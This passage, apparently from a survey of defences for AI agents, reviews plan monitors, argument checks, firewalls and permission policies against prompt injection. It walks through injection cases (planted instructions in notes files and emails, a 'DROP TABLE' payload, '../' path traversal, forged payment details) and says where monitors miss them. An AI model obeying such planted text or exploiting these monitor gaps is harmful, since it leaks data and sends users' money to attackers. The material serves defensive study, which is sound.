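NEXUS counts violations, but none of its nine rules traces data from one step to another. It blocks the leak in the example because two steps each raise a violation. A plan that counted customers for an internal report and then emailed a stranger about something else could raise the same two violations, and NEXUS would block it too. Unless the score was high, it would allow a plan whose steps each pass the rules but are dangerous together.

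Robot plans show this second problem clearly. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that plans to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe given the kitchen's initial state, but together they may start a fire. The paper's detector, also called PlanGuard, takes a picture of the scene, the user's instruction and the complete plan. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a reason.

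To train it, Chen and colleagues combined 28 kinds of scene with 12 kinds of hazard and created pairs of tasks that differed in one detail of the instruction or the surroundings. Planning models wrote plans for these tasks, and three other models labelled the plans by majority vote. Human experts also labelled a random 1 percent of the training data, and the majority vote agreed with them in 96 percent of cases. The final dataset has 13,692 plans for training and 1,992 for testing, and experts reviewed all the test labels. Chen and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, on this data and then on the outputs of a 27-billion-parameter model.

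The larger detector, PlanGuard-2B, reached an average F1 of 87.2 percent on the test plans. Claude Opus 4.6, a general model that received the same information, reached 80.7 percent. EMBGuard-2B, which judges one step at a time, reached 69.0 percent, and the content filter Llama Guard 4 reached 29.6 percent. PlanGuard had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same pipeline as the test, though three of the four test subsets contained scenes, hazards or planners not in its training data.

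A smaller test, with 50 tasks, isolates the value of reading the whole plan. Each task has one safe and one unsafe plan, and every step of the unsafe plans looks safe by itself. Chen and colleagues ran each detector first on single steps, counting a plan as unsafe if the detector flagged any step, and then on complete plans. The counts below are derived from their reported accuracy and F1.

| Detector | Unsafe plans flagged, by step | Unsafe plans flagged, whole plan | Safe plans flagged, by step | Safe plans flagged, whole plan |
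|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard-2B | 32 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| PlanGuard-0.8B | 31 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| PlanGuard-2B | 30 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

PlanGuard-2B caught 14 more unsafe plans when it read whole plans, but it also raised three more false alarms. It still flagged more than half of the safe plans, which would make it hard to use on tasks like these. The test also puts step-by-step checking at a disadvantage, because the detectors judged every step against the picture taken at the start. A monitor on a working robot could take a new picture before each step, so it might notice, before the napkins arrived, that the burner was on.

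### When the agent departs from its plan

Checking a plan in advance is difficult mainly because the agent chooses later steps after reading the results of earlier ones. The office assistant might declare a harmless plan to read the notes, query sales totals and email the leadership team. If the notes contain a planted instruction, the assistant may instead query the customer table, which was not in the plan the monitor approved.

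Agents often depart from their plans, even when nobody attacks them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans and then work through the tasks in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in view but no software enforcing it. The four benchmarks covered web browsing, software repair and household tasks. The share of runs in which the model carried out all the declared steps in order ranged from 12 percent, for Gemma-4-26B on software repair, to 68 percent, for DeepSeek-V4 on one of the web benchmarks. The share was generally lower for longer plans. On that web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4's share fell from 85 percent for plans of four or five steps to 25 percent for plans of more than ten.

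For safety monitoring, even these figures are too generous, because Oota and colleagues allowed extra actions between the declared steps. That makes sense for measuring whether the agent completed its plan, but the office assistant could email the customer list to a stranger and still be counted as following its plan perfectly.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that periodically reminding the agent of its plan helped somewhat, reducing departures from the plan and improving results. It also found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan, so a monitor that holds an agent to its first plan can worsen the agent's performance.

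An agent sometimes has to depart from its plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. The agent can't know which code to change until it reads the failure log, and each change can produce a different failure. Monitors can deal with changing plans in three main ways.

| Approach | What happens when the agent wants an unplanned step | Main weakness |
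|---|---|---|
| Check again before each call | The monitor judges the new step | It may mistake a harmless change for an attack, or the reverse |
| Fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted data | The agent can't take the step | Some tasks can't be planned in advance |
| Return the plan with constraints, or ask for a new one | The agent can act within the constraints or plan again | The constraints may be too loose, and planted text may shape the new plan |

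### Checking again before each call

The simplest remedy is to run the plan monitor again whenever the plan changes. NEXUS takes about 0.2 milliseconds per plan, so an operator could run it before every call. Each check should include both completed and remaining steps. Otherwise the monitor could receive the query and the email as two separate plans, each with only one violation.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), which is unrelated to the robot detector of the same name, instead compares each call with a list of expected calls. A separate planning model writes this list from only the user's request and the available tools. The monitor allows a call that exactly matches one on the list and blocks a call to any tool that the list doesn't include. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

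On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, this method reduced the share of successful attacks from 72.8 percent to zero. To make the test harder, Gong and Deng had told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it flagged 27 percent of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38 percent in the other. These false alarms occurred because two models may write the same date differently, such as "last_week" and "lastweek". Adding the model that judges differences reduced the rates to 1 and 3 percent.

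The design has some gaps. The reference doesn't record the order or number of calls, so an agent could repeat an approved payment and each copy would match. The model that judges differences also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which a planted instruction may have influenced. Gong and Deng also assume that in harmless cases outside content should not affect what the agent decides to do. This assumption fails for the coding agent whenever a failure log leads it to use a tool that the planning model did not expect.

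### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Another approach makes it impossible for outside content to change the plan. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses two language models. As *SPA* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any tool has run. A quarantined model reads the untrusted tool outputs, but it can't modify the program, and the privileged model never receives the values that the program produces. Separate software checks each tool call against rules for that tool. For the office assistant, the program might be:

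```
totals = query_database("sales by region, July to September")
notes = read_file("q3_review_notes.txt")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("leadership@company.example", totals + summary)
```

A planted instruction in the notes could make the summary false or misleading, but it couldn't add a query for customer data or change the recipient. The protection is weaker if the program has to get the recipient from the notes. If the program used the quarantined model to find the auditor's address there, an attacker who had tampered with the notes could substitute their own. The program would run as written and send the report to the attacker, unless the rules for `send_email` rejected an address from that source.

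*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what fixed plans can guarantee, using a proof assistant to check every step. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't also leak. This definition permits intended disclosures, such as sending the user's free times in reply to a genuine meeting request.

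A fixed plan alone doesn't meet this standard if the model that carries it out can still call tools. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the agent looks up her account number along the way. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. The plan doesn't include this fetch, but the agent has a tool for it and obeys. The remedy is a "fence", which permanently revokes every tool a planted instruction could trigger as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan secure against leaks through the content and order of the agent's messages, provided that each planted instruction triggers a single call and the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance.

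The guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent finishes its task. The office assistant could lose access to `transfer` when it opens the notes and still write its report, but it couldn't deliver the report if it lost `send_email` at that point. Dongol notes that even a monitor that refuses every call counts as secure.

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager forwards an email from a caterer, and the user tells the agent to deal with whatever it requests and pay from the team account. An attacker has added new bank details and a request for the attendee list to the email. A plan made before the agent reads the email stops both attacks, but it can't include the caterer's genuine requests.

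A program with branches can cover some uncertainty. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the two-model design to agents that operate a computer's screen, and found that a single plan written in advance could still work. The planner has to anticipate what might be on the screen and what might go wrong. Vague tasks make the number of branches grow exponentially. With ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties, a plan might need to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

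### Replanning with limited information

*Trident* allows the plan to change but limits the influence of untrusted content on it. Its planning model never reads the caterer's email. It can send a quarantined model queries with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. The planner can pass other content, such as the text of a message, to a tool but can't read it.

The monitor counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among four options uses two. A separate budget covers feedback that an attacker could trigger, such as a refused call. *Trident* proves that with β bits for answers and σ bits for feedback, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, provided the trusted inputs and randomness stay the same. With eight bits for answers and four for feedback, the limit is 4,096 sequences.

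This limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but a single harmful payment among the 4,096 would be enough to cause damage. The monitor therefore checks every call against rules that an administrator wrote beforehand, for instance that payments go only to suppliers on file and never exceed $5,000. On 45 new tasks whose plans depend on outside content, the system completed 54 to 74 percent while under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more tasks than any other defence in the comparison. With a person available to approve calls, none of the tested attacks succeeded.

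Deciding when to replan is also difficult. *Kaer* (2026), a design for teams of cooperating agents, makes a new plan only when part of the task fails. In one test, the original plan left out some of the data sources that the task required, but each part reported success, so the system never replanned. Adding a language model to check the output of parts that reported success helped the system complete more tasks. Failure reports can also carry attacks. In a version of the system that passed these reports to the planner as free text, instructions planted in them were more effective than instructions planted in ordinary data.

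### Returning the plan with constraints

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a plan monitor that can approve a plan on the condition that its tools work within stated limits. The system first estimates a profile of the user from past conversations and writes safety criteria for that person. The monitor then compares the agent's plan with these criteria. It can pass the plan unchanged, attach constraints such as a maximum value or a limit on the number of calls, or ask for a new plan with a short hint about what to change. It can also refuse if no safe plan exists. The monitor may add restrictions but never rewrites the plan itself. A separate tool firewall enforces the constraints on every call.

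In one case, a financially secure user asks for an automatic transfer of $500 a month to a savings account. The plan monitor limits the transfer tool to one call per 60 seconds and requires the user's confirmation. The rate limit alone offers little protection because it would still allow 60 transfers an hour, or $30,000 at $500 each. A cap of $500 a month to one named account would match the request much better. The case also didn't test the limit, since the agent's final reply only explained how to set up the transfer.

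Wu and colleagues evaluated the whole system on about 2,900 requests for which the right answer depended on the user, such as a request for a large cake when the user has diabetes. The system correctly allowed or refused 79.7 percent of them, compared with 61.9 percent for GPT-4o given only the request. It refused 61.6 percent of the requests it should have refused. In a separate evaluation, three language models judged 91.2 percent of cases safe with the plan monitor and 78.0 percent without it. Neither evaluation measured whether the plan monitor's constraints were correct, or whether they would stop a planted instruction.

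Unlike a verdict on the whole plan, constraints remain useful when the agent departs from the plan. If a monitor approves the office assistant's harmless sales plan and the assistant then follows the instructions in the notes file, the approval offers no protection. A constraint that `send_email` may only send to company addresses would still stop it from emailing the customer list to the stranger.

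## Checking the arguments of a tool call

A rule that `send_email` may only send to company addresses checks one argument of one call. Without access to arguments, a monitor can compare only tool names, so it can't distinguish a payment of $900 from one of $90,000. *VIGIL* (2026) is a monitor that enforces written specifications. In a test, removing its access to argument values cut recall by 31.9 percentage points and precision by 11.6.

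Argument checks need different amounts of information. Suppose the employee writes to the office assistant, "Read the Q3 review notes, then pay Harbour Print $900 for the brochures." The correct calls are `read_file("sales/q3_review_notes.txt")` and `transfer(to="Harbour Print", amount=900)`. The first table shows four kinds of check on the transfer, each of which catches the error that the check above it missed.

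| Check | Information it needs | Error caught | Error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and schema | The tool's definition | `amount="nine hundred"` | `amount=-900` |
| Range | The operator's limits, here $0 to $10,000 | `amount=-900` | `to="Harbour Print'; DROP TABLE payments; --"` |
| Forbidden patterns | A list of suspicious text | The database command in `to` | `amount=9000` |
| Agreement with the request | The user's words and earlier tool results | `amount=9000` | An account number from a forged invoice |

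The command in the second row could delete the payments table if the payment software pasted the recipient's name straight into a database query. The file call goes through the same checks.

| Check | Error caught | Error missed |
|---|---|---|
| Type and schema | No path at all | `payroll/salaries.csv` |
| Range, here only the `sales/` folder | `payroll/salaries.csv` | `sales/../payroll/salaries.csv` |
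| Forbidden patterns | The `../` in the path | `sales/q2_review_notes.txt` |
| Agreement with the request | `sales/q2_review_notes.txt` | The right file, with a planted instruction inside |

The characters `../` move up one folder, so the path starts in the permitted folder and ends in payroll. A range check that tests only the start of the path would allow it.

### Type and schema

A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's arguments. It lists their names and types, marks which ones are required, and may give a fixed set of allowed values. Software can check a call against the schema exactly, without a language model.

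Some systems go further and prevent the model from writing anything that doesn't fit the schema. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this on three small open models with a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. For Qwen3-8B, the share of well-formed calls rose from 84.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote only well-formed calls, and their shares of correct calls stayed at 55.5 and 54.5 percent. All three models still got more than 40 percent of their calls wrong when every call was well-formed. Mistral-7B also called a tool in 54 percent of cases where none of the available tools suited the request, and such calls can still fit the schema.

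Most argument errors are wrong values. *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios from tool specifications, sorted 360 records with faulty arguments by their worst fault. The value was inaccurate in 223 of them, while 58 had a wrong name, a wrong type or a missing argument. A fixed list of allowed values can't prevent all of these errors, because the agent can choose the wrong value from the list. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of company workflows, found that choosing the wrong listed value was the most common error in the meaning of arguments.

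An agent can also use error messages to repair a harmful call. In one attack on the financial agent that Jia and colleagues tested, someone posing as a colleague asked for executives' pay data, which lay outside the scope of the audit. The agent's first calls failed because they lacked required arguments such as a scope and a justification. The agent added the missing arguments, and the tool released the data.

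### Ranges and current conditions

A range check compares a value with preset limits, such as a maximum payment or a permitted folder. The limits must allow legitimate use. A $10,000 limit lets the mistaken $9,000 payment through, while a $1,000 limit would stop it but also block payment of every genuine invoice over $1,000.

An operator can write fixed limits for a few important arguments, but an agent may have hundreds of tools, with too many arguments to cover this way. *Gecko* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether values make sense given each argument's description. Its prompt covers problems such as an interest rate outside 0 to 1 or a date in the wrong format. The prompt also instructs the model to accept a value when unsure, which reduces false alarms but lets doubtful values through.

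Other checks compare the arguments with the current environment. *StateMirror* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, checks conditions such as whether a line number exists in a file. For the office assistant, a similar check would catch an invented filename but accept `payroll/salaries.csv`, because that file exists.

Some of these checks give certain answers and others only raise suspicion, so a monitor can respond to them differently. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does this for command-line instructions. Its exact checks blocked half of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones. Its less certain checks only issued warnings, and did so for 7.0 percent of valid commands.

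### Searching nested arguments for forbidden patterns

Pattern checks search for text that often appears in attacks or leaks, such as passwords, paths to sensitive files, suspicious web addresses and database commands. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that processes a call in five steps and applies such checks before the tool runs. In the paper's example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback, but a planted instruction leads it to propose a database query containing `DROP TABLE audit_log`.

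1. Software attached to the agent intercepts the call and pauses the agent.
2. The firewall extracts all the text from the arguments, including text inside nested lists and objects, down to 32 levels. It collects at most 10,000 pieces of text and flags the call as suspicious if it has to leave any out.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns. Seven cover database injection, four cover paths such as `../`, four cover shell commands, three cover prompt injection and two cover sensitive files. The last two cover personal data and attempts to send data outside.
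4. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which take the form of schemas.
5. It allows calls with low or medium risk, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds calls with high or critical risk for a person to review. The agent stays paused during the review, which can last up to five minutes.

Step 2 matters because an attacker could hide a harmful path deep inside an argument, where a top-level check would miss it. The firewall found attacks 9 and 20 levels down. It also flagged a call with an attack 50 levels down, because the call exceeded the depth limit.

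The firewall stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues chose those attacks from known techniques, which the firewall's patterns are designed to detect. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent.

On 500 harmless calls, the firewall raised six false alarms, a rate of 1.2 percent. All six were legitimate database queries containing "OR". Attackers use "OR" to make a condition always true, but analysts also use it to select the North or South region. At 1,000 calls a day, this rate would mean 12 false alarms a day. The rate could be quite different for the office assistant, because one pattern looks for email addresses, and every `send_email` call contains one.

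Yuan and colleagues suggest reducing these false alarms with exceptions for particular tools. But in their design these exceptions rank below the content of the arguments, so it is unclear how an exception could let through a query that the content scan has flagged.

The firewall added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. These times come from a local installation and exclude human review. They are negligible compared with the seconds that a language model often takes to respond.

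Pattern checks can perform much worse on ordinary material than on test cases. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran several scanners for passwords and keys on 292,527 lines of real code, and their ranking was the reverse of that on synthetic tests. One scanner reported ten findings, all false alarms. Six were copies of a web address template in the documentation, with the words "username" and "password" as placeholders.

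A pattern check can also improve results for one type of plan without changing the overall score. Hossain and colleagues found that the argument inspector in NEXUS made no difference to overall F1 but raised F1 from 0.273 to 1.000 for plans that accessed sensitive data.

Any of these checks can also fail if the call changes afterward. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0 percent of the shell calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, in sessions recorded on Windows. A monitor should therefore inspect the call in the form that will run.

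### Wrong arguments that cause no error

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures the damage from a single wrong argument that fits the schema. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After an agent wrote its first call, the test software changed one argument, for example replacing London with Manchester, one patient's number with another's, or a date with one 180 days away. The agent received the result of the altered call and continued. Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task, giving 1,085 pairs across seven models, and used fixed code to check the executed calls and the final answers.

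The altered argument raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In the 376 pairs where the altered run completed at least one call and no call failed validation, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. The agents rarely noticed the mistake. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from a correct to a wrong outcome, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Two models showed almost no effect, mainly because they seldom completed a valid call that the test could corrupt. The models were fairly old and worked without the tools' schemas, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

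Gurram also tested a monitor with fixed rules, which took about 7 microseconds per trace. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The error rule flagged 12 of 374 traces with a wrong argument (3.2 percent) and 13 traces of the same tasks without one (3.5 percent), which is no better than flagging traces at random. The altered calls ran normally, so they produced no tool errors for the rule to detect.

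The monitor never compared the arguments with the request, so this is evidence against waiting for errors, not against checking arguments. Gurram made that comparison on recorded traces, and it separated the altered runs from the unaltered ones. But the experiment created the errors by making arguments differ from the request, so the comparison's success was partly guaranteed.

### Comparing a monitor with random abstention

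A monitor that withholds answers reduces the number of wrong answers even if it chooses which ones to withhold at random. The share of tasks that still get a wrong answer is then:

remaining wrong answers = original error rate × (1 − share withheld)

In one of Gurram's tests, GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 55.8 percent of 600 tasks without the monitor and 32.8 percent with it. The monitor withheld 33.5 percent of the answers. Withholding the same share at random would have left 0.558 × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1 percent wrong. So of the 23.0-percentage-point drop, 18.7 points came from answering fewer tasks and only 4.3 from choosing which answers to withhold.

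The monitor's error rule was much more accurate than its number rule. The error rule withheld 139 answers, and the agent had been wrong on 85 percent of those tasks without the monitor. The number rule withheld 62 answers, and the agent had been wrong on only 24 percent of those tasks, far below its overall error rate. The number rule often wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

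Those error rates came from a crude text comparison. When Gurram scored 475 of the tasks with the more reliable fixed code, the small benefit disappeared. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had been wrong on 100 of these, while 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. The number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41 with the monitor. Some of the difference comes from variation between runs, since two identical runs disagreed on about 15 percent of tasks, but there is no sign in these results that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

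A gate should be compared with one that blocks the same share of calls at random, because blocking a third of all calls at random will stop about a third of the harmful ones.

### Agreement with the user's request

The $9,000 payment is wrong only because the employee asked for $900, so a monitor needs the request to detect it. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a monitor called ProvenanceGuard for this kind of error. It uses a language model to ask three questions about each call:

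1. Does the tool suit the current part of the task? If the user wants to request $30 from someone, a tool that sends money does not.
2. Can the monitor trace the arguments to the request or to earlier tool results? The values need not match word for word. For example, $1,700 follows from two months' rent at $850.
3. Does the request support only one action? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could reasonably pay it or decline it, so the monitor blocks the payment and the agent has to ask.

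The second question applies only to values that the agent should take from a source, such as an email's recipient. The agent has to compose the email's body itself, so ProvenanceGuard can't check whether the body is right.

The test on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, included 62 runs with wrong actions and 326 successful runs. The table gives averages over 11 language models.

| Method | Runs with wrong actions missed | Successful runs interrupted |
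|---|---|---|
| Judge that decides directly | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| Judge told to trace the call, in one step | 20.9% | 36.8% |
| ProvenanceGuard, in three stages | 18.7% | 13.0% |

Telling the judge to trace the call produced most of the reduction in misses, and using separate stages produced the drop in interruptions. ProvenanceGuard caught 81.3 percent of the runs with wrong actions and interrupted 13.0 percent of the successful ones. It may perform differently in real use because it relies on the agents' plans, which GPT-5 reconstructed from the agents' actions for the test.

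These checks are also slow. ProvenanceGuard took 2.9 seconds per case with one small commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a model running locally, hundreds of times the delay of the pattern firewall. It checks only tools that change something, to limit interruptions, so it would catch the $9,000 payment but allow the assistant to read the Q2 notes instead of the Q3 notes.

A monitor can combine quick checks by fixed rules with slower checks by language models. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses rules to check the schema and language models to check the meaning of the arguments. It can also convert dates and currencies to the format that a tool expects, and it returns rejected calls to the agent with suggested corrections. In a test on airline tasks with GPT-4o, the success rate on a single attempt rose only from 47.0 to 48.5 percent,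 while the share of tasks completed on all four attempts rose from 26 to 30 percent.

A value can appear in an earlier tool result and still be untrustworthy. The monitor in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) instructs its language model to accept any recipient, amount or ID that appears in an earlier tool result. If the notes file contains a stranger's address, an email to that address would pass. To prevent this, a monitor has to check where the value came from, as well as whether it appears in the run.

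### Warning signs specific to finance

General checks have no way to recognise that a particular product code is risky. The system that Jia and colleagues built for financial agents, FinHarness, adds three warning signs for arguments: 0.40 for a large amount, 0.35 for a phrase typical of prompt injection and 0.25 for a high-risk product code. The system adds these values and caps the total at 0.70. It calculates four other scores, for the tool's permission level, dangerous parameters, facts found during the run and the order of steps. The risk of the call is the highest of the five scores:

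tool risk = max(permission, dangerous parameters, argument signs, facts, order)

Taking the maximum means one serious warning is enough, but it can make the argument signs irrelevant. Tools with the highest permission level score 0.80, more than the argument signs can reach. If `transfer` is one of these tools and the other three scores are lower, every payment gets the same risk.

| Payment | Permission score | Argument signs | Maximum |
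|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Large amount | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Large amount, high-risk product | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Large amount, high-risk product, injection phrase | 0.80 | 0.70 (capped) | 0.80 |

This affects how carefully the system checks the payment. The system adds up the risk of the last five steps and uses a stronger judge if the total exceeds 1.0. Any of the four payments would go to the weaker judge if it were the first step of a run. Either judge still receives the individual warning signs and the arguments, so the missing information affects only the choice of judge. Another formula, 1 − (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.65) = 0.93, would give the third payment a higher risk than the first. But it treats the warnings as independent and could exaggerate the risk when two of them reflect the same fact.

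In tests on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, the system reduced the attack success rate from 38.3 to 15.0 percent, while the share of legitimate cases approved fell from 41.1 to 39.3 percent. With the stronger judge at every step, 8.4 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.8 percent for the same judge without the system's warning signs and memory. Jia and colleagues did not test the system with only the argument signs removed, so it is unknown how much those signs contributed to the improvement.

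The rules were little help with unfamiliar tools. On 16 banking-related cases from another benchmark, which contained planted instructions, they never gave a risk above 0.04. In one case, the user asked for details of a GitHub account, and the account's profile contained an instruction to email a list of the user's payees to a stranger. The judge blocked the search for payees because it was unrelated to the user's request.

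Free-text arguments can mislead even the stronger judge. In one attack, a message asked the agent to change the amount of a violation in an audit record and supplied the argument `"reason": "Data entry error correction"`. The stronger judge approved further changes to the record as a routine correction. The system let through 6 of 24 direct attacks like this one, while a weaker judge that checked each step without the warning signs let through 2.

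## Permissions and approvals

Whether an agent's credentials allow an action, whether its task requires it, and whether the user has approved it are separate questions. An agent may be able to change an audit record even though its task doesn't require the change and nobody has approved it. Suppose the office assistant is preparing the sales report for the leadership team. Its credentials cover the sales and customer tables, email, and payments up to $10,000, but the company requires an employee to confirm every email to executives.

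| Proposed call | Credentials allow it | Task needs it | Employee has approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_database("sales by region, July to September")` | Yes | Yes | Yes, by asking for the report |
| `send_email` with the report to the leadership team | Yes | Yes | Not until the employee confirms it |
| `transfer(to="Harbour Print", amount=900)` | Yes | No | No |
| `read_file("payroll/salaries.csv")` | No | No | No |

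The credentials allow the payment to Harbour Print, but the task doesn't need it. Least privilege therefore has to apply to each task, so the gate's rules must change with the task. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that a fixed policy for all tasks is too coarse. Publishing files to the code-hosting site GitHub may be what the user wants for one project, but it may be a serious leak if a file contains a secret key.

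### Rules that name a danger

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The agent should make this payment without delay but ask before paying a different Bob.

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule runs just before any transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't a family member, the software pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. The condition `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary function that someone has to write and supply with a list of relatives. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

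Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including household robots and self-driving cars. For the robots, the rules stopped every dangerous task in ten hazard categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The cars obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios.

The researchers report that the rules caught over 90 percent of a coding agent's unsafe programs. In their table, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. The higher figure appears to leave out 58 programs from two categories that turned out not to contain the flaw the instructions had asked for, which leaves 333 of 364, or 91 percent. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless and let them run.

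Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results provide little evidence of how well the rules would handle dangers that nobody anticipated. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from a few examples and tested those rules on new cases. o1's rules caught 87 percent of the risky code, prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, and had a recall of 71 percent for the robots.

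A rule set can be too narrow to cover some kinds of unsafe behaviour. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran AgentSpec with three rules, against deleting files, uploading data and accessing system files. Its test included unsafe behaviour that none of these rules covered, such as agents drifting from their role or rewriting their goal.

### Rules that list what a task needs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, reverse the default, so the gate blocks every call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and a "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule. This one permits Slack messages only to the account `alice`:

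```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

A language model writes the rules for each task and can revise them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email.

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack.
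3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the model limits Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it may propose allowing `send_email`.

Before any change takes effect, a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the change is automatic only when:

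A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This condition holds in step 3, which only removes permissions. It fails in steps 2 and 4, so those changes need approval. A change that removes one permission and adds another also needs approval, because the new policy allows something the old one didn't. The model therefore can't give the agent new permissions without approval, even if an attacker has misled it.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But the approver in these tests accepted every expansion, so the solver's comparison did not block any, and the improvement came from the policies. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial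 policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

A narrow policy can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

### Who writes the policy

Exact enforcement is only as good as the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes writing them by hand. Having a language model write the rules saves work, but Progent's model reads tool results when it revises a policy, and an attacker may have written those results.

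*Trident* measured this risk on its 45 tasks whose plans depend on outside content. When every policy change was approved, 7.0 to 41.8 percent of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. Even if a reviewer had rejected every request that named the attacker's target, 5.8 to 11.9 percent would have succeeded. A request to allow email to any address, for example, would not name the target.

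Trident's own policy-writing model never reads tool results. It receives only the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy that an administrator wrote before deployment. In the caterer example, where the user asks the agent to handle a forwarded email and pay from the team account, there are three layers of policy:

- The root policy applies to every task. It allows email within the company and to suppliers' contacts, and payments of up to $5,000 to any of three suppliers on file.
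- The task ceiling limits this task. The model writes it from the request, and it allows one payment, plus replies to the manager and one supplier contact.
- The task policy covers what the agent may do now. At the start, the agent can read the forwarded email and reply to the manager, but it can't pay anyone.

The payment rule begins as a template that allows one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, where θ must come from a supplier's record on file. When the agent looks up the caterer, ordinary software fills in θ from the record. The email can therefore influence which of the three suppliers gets paid, but it can't supply a new account number.

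Before the task starts, a checker tests whether each layer stays within the one above it:

A(task) ⊆ A(ceiling) ⊆ A(root)

L(task) ⊆ L(ceiling) ⊆ L(root)

A(template with θ) ⊆ A(ceiling), for every permitted θ

A is again the set of individual calls that a policy allows, and L is the set of call sequences it allows. The check on calls would catch a ceiling that allows a $6,000 payment. The check on sequences would catch a task policy that allows two $3,000 payments under a ceiling that allows only one payment. The template check covers all three suppliers because any of them could turn out to be the caterer. If a check fails, the model gets a counterexample and a limited number of attempts to correct the policy.

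| Call proposed during the task | Result |
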